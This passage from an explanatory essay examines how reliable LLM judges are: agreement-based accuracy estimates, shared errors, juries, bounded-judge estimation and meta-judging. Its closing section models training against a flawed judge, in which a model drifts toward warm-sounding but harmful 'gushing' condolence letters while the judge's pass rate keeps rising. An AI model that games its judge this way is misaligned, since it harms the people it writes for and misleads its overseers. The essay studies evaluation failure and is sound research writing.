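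Researchers may skip the comparison because suitable readers are hard to find, but the shortage of text that makes readers scarce also tends to make the judge worse. One study in the review covered 25 languages and found that judges' verdicts had low consistency (a kappa of about 0.3), especially in low-resource languages. Judges that were larger or trained on more languages were not reliably better. In another study, GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people when people disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and those not written in the Latin alphabet. A tester could easily conclude that a model writes good Yorùbá when the judge fails to detect its mistakes.

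### What agreement alone can reveal

A tester with three judges and no human ratings can sometimes work out how accurate each judge is just from how often each pair agrees. This requires that the judges' errors are independent and that each judge is as accurate on good letters as on bad ones.

Let a₁ and a₂ be the accuracies of two judges. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

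Now let r = 2a − 1. This is 1 for a judge who is always right, 0 for one who tosses a coin and −1 for one who is always wrong. Substituting a = (1 + r)/2 gives

2 × agreement − 1 = r₁r₂

If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of letters, judges 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and judges 2 and 3 on 62 per cent, then

r₁r₂ = 0.48, r₁r₃ = 0.32, r₂r₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives r₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So r₁ could be 0.8, which makes r₂ 0.6 and r₃ 0.4. The tester then gets accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 without reading any letters.

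But r₁ could also be −0.8, with r₂ = −0.6 and r₃ = −0.4. The accuracies would then be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the judges would agree exactly as often. The equations can't distinguish three good judges from three that are reliably wrong, but a few human ratings can. If the first judge's accuracy is 0.9, it will be right about at least three of five letters more than 99 per cent of the time. If its accuracy is 0.1, it will hardly ever get that many right.

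Shared errors distort the accuracy estimates more. If three judges are each right 60 per cent of the time but always give the same verdict, they agree on every letter, and the equations give each an accuracy of 100 per cent. The estimates are also too high in less extreme cases. Suppose that each judge is right 70 per cent of the time, that all three give the same verdict on half the letters, and that they err independently on the rest. Any two then agree on 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 79 per cent of letters, and the equations give each judge an accuracy of 88 per cent.

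Tiwari's two judges show how large this effect can be. If their scores had shared only the quality that people perceived, they would have correlated at about 0.275 × 0.340 = 0.09. The actual correlation was 0.531, so both judges' scores evidently also depended on something else, which was largely the same for both.

With a fourth judge, the tester can check whether the judges' errors are independent, because r₁r₂ × r₃r₄ should then equal r₁r₃ × r₂r₄. If the products differ by more than chance would explain, some of the judges share errors. But the check can't detect an error that all four share in the same way. If the tester wants to know whether a letter suits the widow, but all four judges respond to whether it sounds warm, the equations will accurately measure how well each judge detects warmth.

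The other assumption, that a judge is equally accurate on good and bad letters, often fails too. A generous judge is more accurate on good letters. The tester then needs the full pattern of verdicts, not just how often each pair of judges agrees.

### Juries and "boundedly bad" judges

Several judges can also vote. If three judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 err independently, the majority is right 90.2 per cent of the time, barely better than the best judge alone. Voting helps more when three independent judges each have an accuracy of 0.8, since their majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time.

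Feng and colleagues found that a panel of strong models contradicted itself only slightly less often than its best member, on 24.5 per cent of the harder pairs compared with 25.0 per cent. Copies of one model often did worse when they debated before deciding. Debate raised the contradiction rate of a small Qwen model from 39 to 65 per cent, although a larger version improved on the same pairs. Contradictions fell more, by about 16 per cent, when a judge wrote down its criteria once for each question and applied them to every pair.

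Li and colleagues try to give more weight to the judges most likely to be right about a particular text. They train a program on human ratings to predict, from features such as length and difficult words, whether each of ten judges will come close to the human score. For each text, they choose the judges with the highest predicted reliability and weight their scores accordingly. If judges with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 give scores of 2, 4 and 4, the result is 3.1, while a plain average would be 3.3. Li and colleagues report that this method matches human ratings better than single judges or fixed juries. The improvement depends on the human ratings, since one couldn't tell from agreement among the judges which of them to trust.

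With human ratings, even one mediocre judge can be useful for estimating how often a model fails. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, combine a small set of responses that people have rated with a large set that only the judge has seen. If θ is the true share of bad letters, the share that the judge flags is

flagged = f + (t − f)θ

where t is the proportion of bad letters it flags and f the proportion of good ones. The judge in the earlier example had t = 0.8 and f = 0.1. If it flags 24 per cent of 10,000 new letters, then θ = (0.24 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.2. A fifth of the letters are bad, not 24 per cent.

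The weak point is that the tester estimates t from only 50 bad letters. Shen and colleagues therefore calculate a range that probably contains t, here roughly 0.72 to 0.85, and another for f. They then find the values of t, f and θ that best fit all the verdicts, keeping t and f within their ranges. Their method reduced the average squared error of the estimate by up to about 9 per cent compared with similar methods. A version that allows the judge's error rates to vary with its confidence reduced it by up to about 30 per cent, with the largest gains when there were few human ratings.

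This method avoids both problems with agreement. The human ratings show whether the judge is reliably right or reliably wrong, and the tester doesn't need several judges with independent errors. But the method assumes that the letters people rated are representative of the rest, so the tester can't reuse the error rates for a new model that makes different mistakes. It also estimates how many letters are bad but doesn't identify which ones.

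### Is checking easier than writing?

People often defend judge models by saying that checking a response is easier than producing one. If so, a weak model might safely check a stronger one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* compares producing a response to answering an open-ended exam question, and checking one to answering a multiple-choice question. A student who can write the answer can usually also pick it from a list, so her score on open-ended questions may set a minimum for her score on multiple-choice ones.

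Checking whether an English sentence has two quite different grammatical readings takes less skill than writing one that does. Most people would need a while to think of "Visiting relatives can be tedious", which can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay, but they would notice both readings within seconds of seeing it. The hard part is searching through possible sentences, which the checker doesn't have to do, though she still needs to know English.

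Checking a translation of the sentence about the man with the *Kater* is not much easier than translating it. To see that "a powerful cat" is wrong, a checker has to know that the German phrase means a bad hangover, and anyone who knows that would have little trouble translating the sentence. Seeing an answer doesn't help a checker who lacks this knowledge. It may even leave her worse off, because a fluent sentence gives her no reason to look anything up.

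Letters of condolence involve both kinds of difficulty. A reader can notice a clumsy sentence that she could not have improved, but she won't notice that a euphemism would upset this widow unless she knows what the writer should have known. The advantage of checking also shrinks when the responses are all fairly good, as the results with six answers from one model suggest. These comparisons matter most when developers use a judge to improve a model.

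### Training a model to satisfy its judge

Developers often use judges for training as well as testing. A model writes several responses to each request, a judge scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model then becomes better at producing whatever the judge rewards, including responses the judge rewards by mistake.

An example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a model writes three kinds of letter. Good letters make up 60 per cent of its output, and the judge passes 90 per cent of them. Clumsy letters make up 38 per cent, and the judge passes 10 per cent of them. The other 2 per cent are gushing letters, which sound warm but assure the widow that she will soon be happy again, and the judge passes 95 per cent of them. In each round of training, the model learns to write the three kinds in the same proportions as they appear among the letters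 that passed.

| Rounds of training | Good | Clumsy | Gushing | Letters the judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% | 60% |
| 1 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 85% |
| 10 | 95% | 0% | 5% | 90% |
| 50 | 67% | 0% | 33% | 92% |
| 100 | 12% | 0% | 88% | 94% |

The letters improve at first, because the judge is right about clumsy ones. Later they get much worse while the pass rate keeps rising. The judge's preference for gushing letters is small, but repeated selection magnifies it. Real training is less tidy than this. Developers can stop early or penalise large changes in how a model writes, but they can't tell from the judge's scores when to stop.

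Using a model to judge the judge doesn't remove the difficulty. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes a method called Meta-Rewarding, in which one model writes responses, judges them, and then judges its own judgements. The verdicts from the last step train it as a judge. Its win rate rose on two tests, from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and from 20.6 to 29.1 per cent on Arena-Hard.

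Those are large gains, but both tests use a language model as the judge. They show that training against one judge can also raise scores from another. We would expect this if the responses were better, but also if the two judges had similar preferences. The developers found that their model preferred longer judgements and corrected for it, but Silva and colleagues still list shared biases between models as an unsolved problem.

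To find out which explanation is right, someone has to read what the trained model writes. Human ratings from before the training are a poor substitute. In the example above, a sample of 200 early letters would have contained about four gushing ones, so passing all four would barely have lowered the judge's rate of agreement with people. After 100 rounds, a new sample of 200 would contain about 176 gushing letters.
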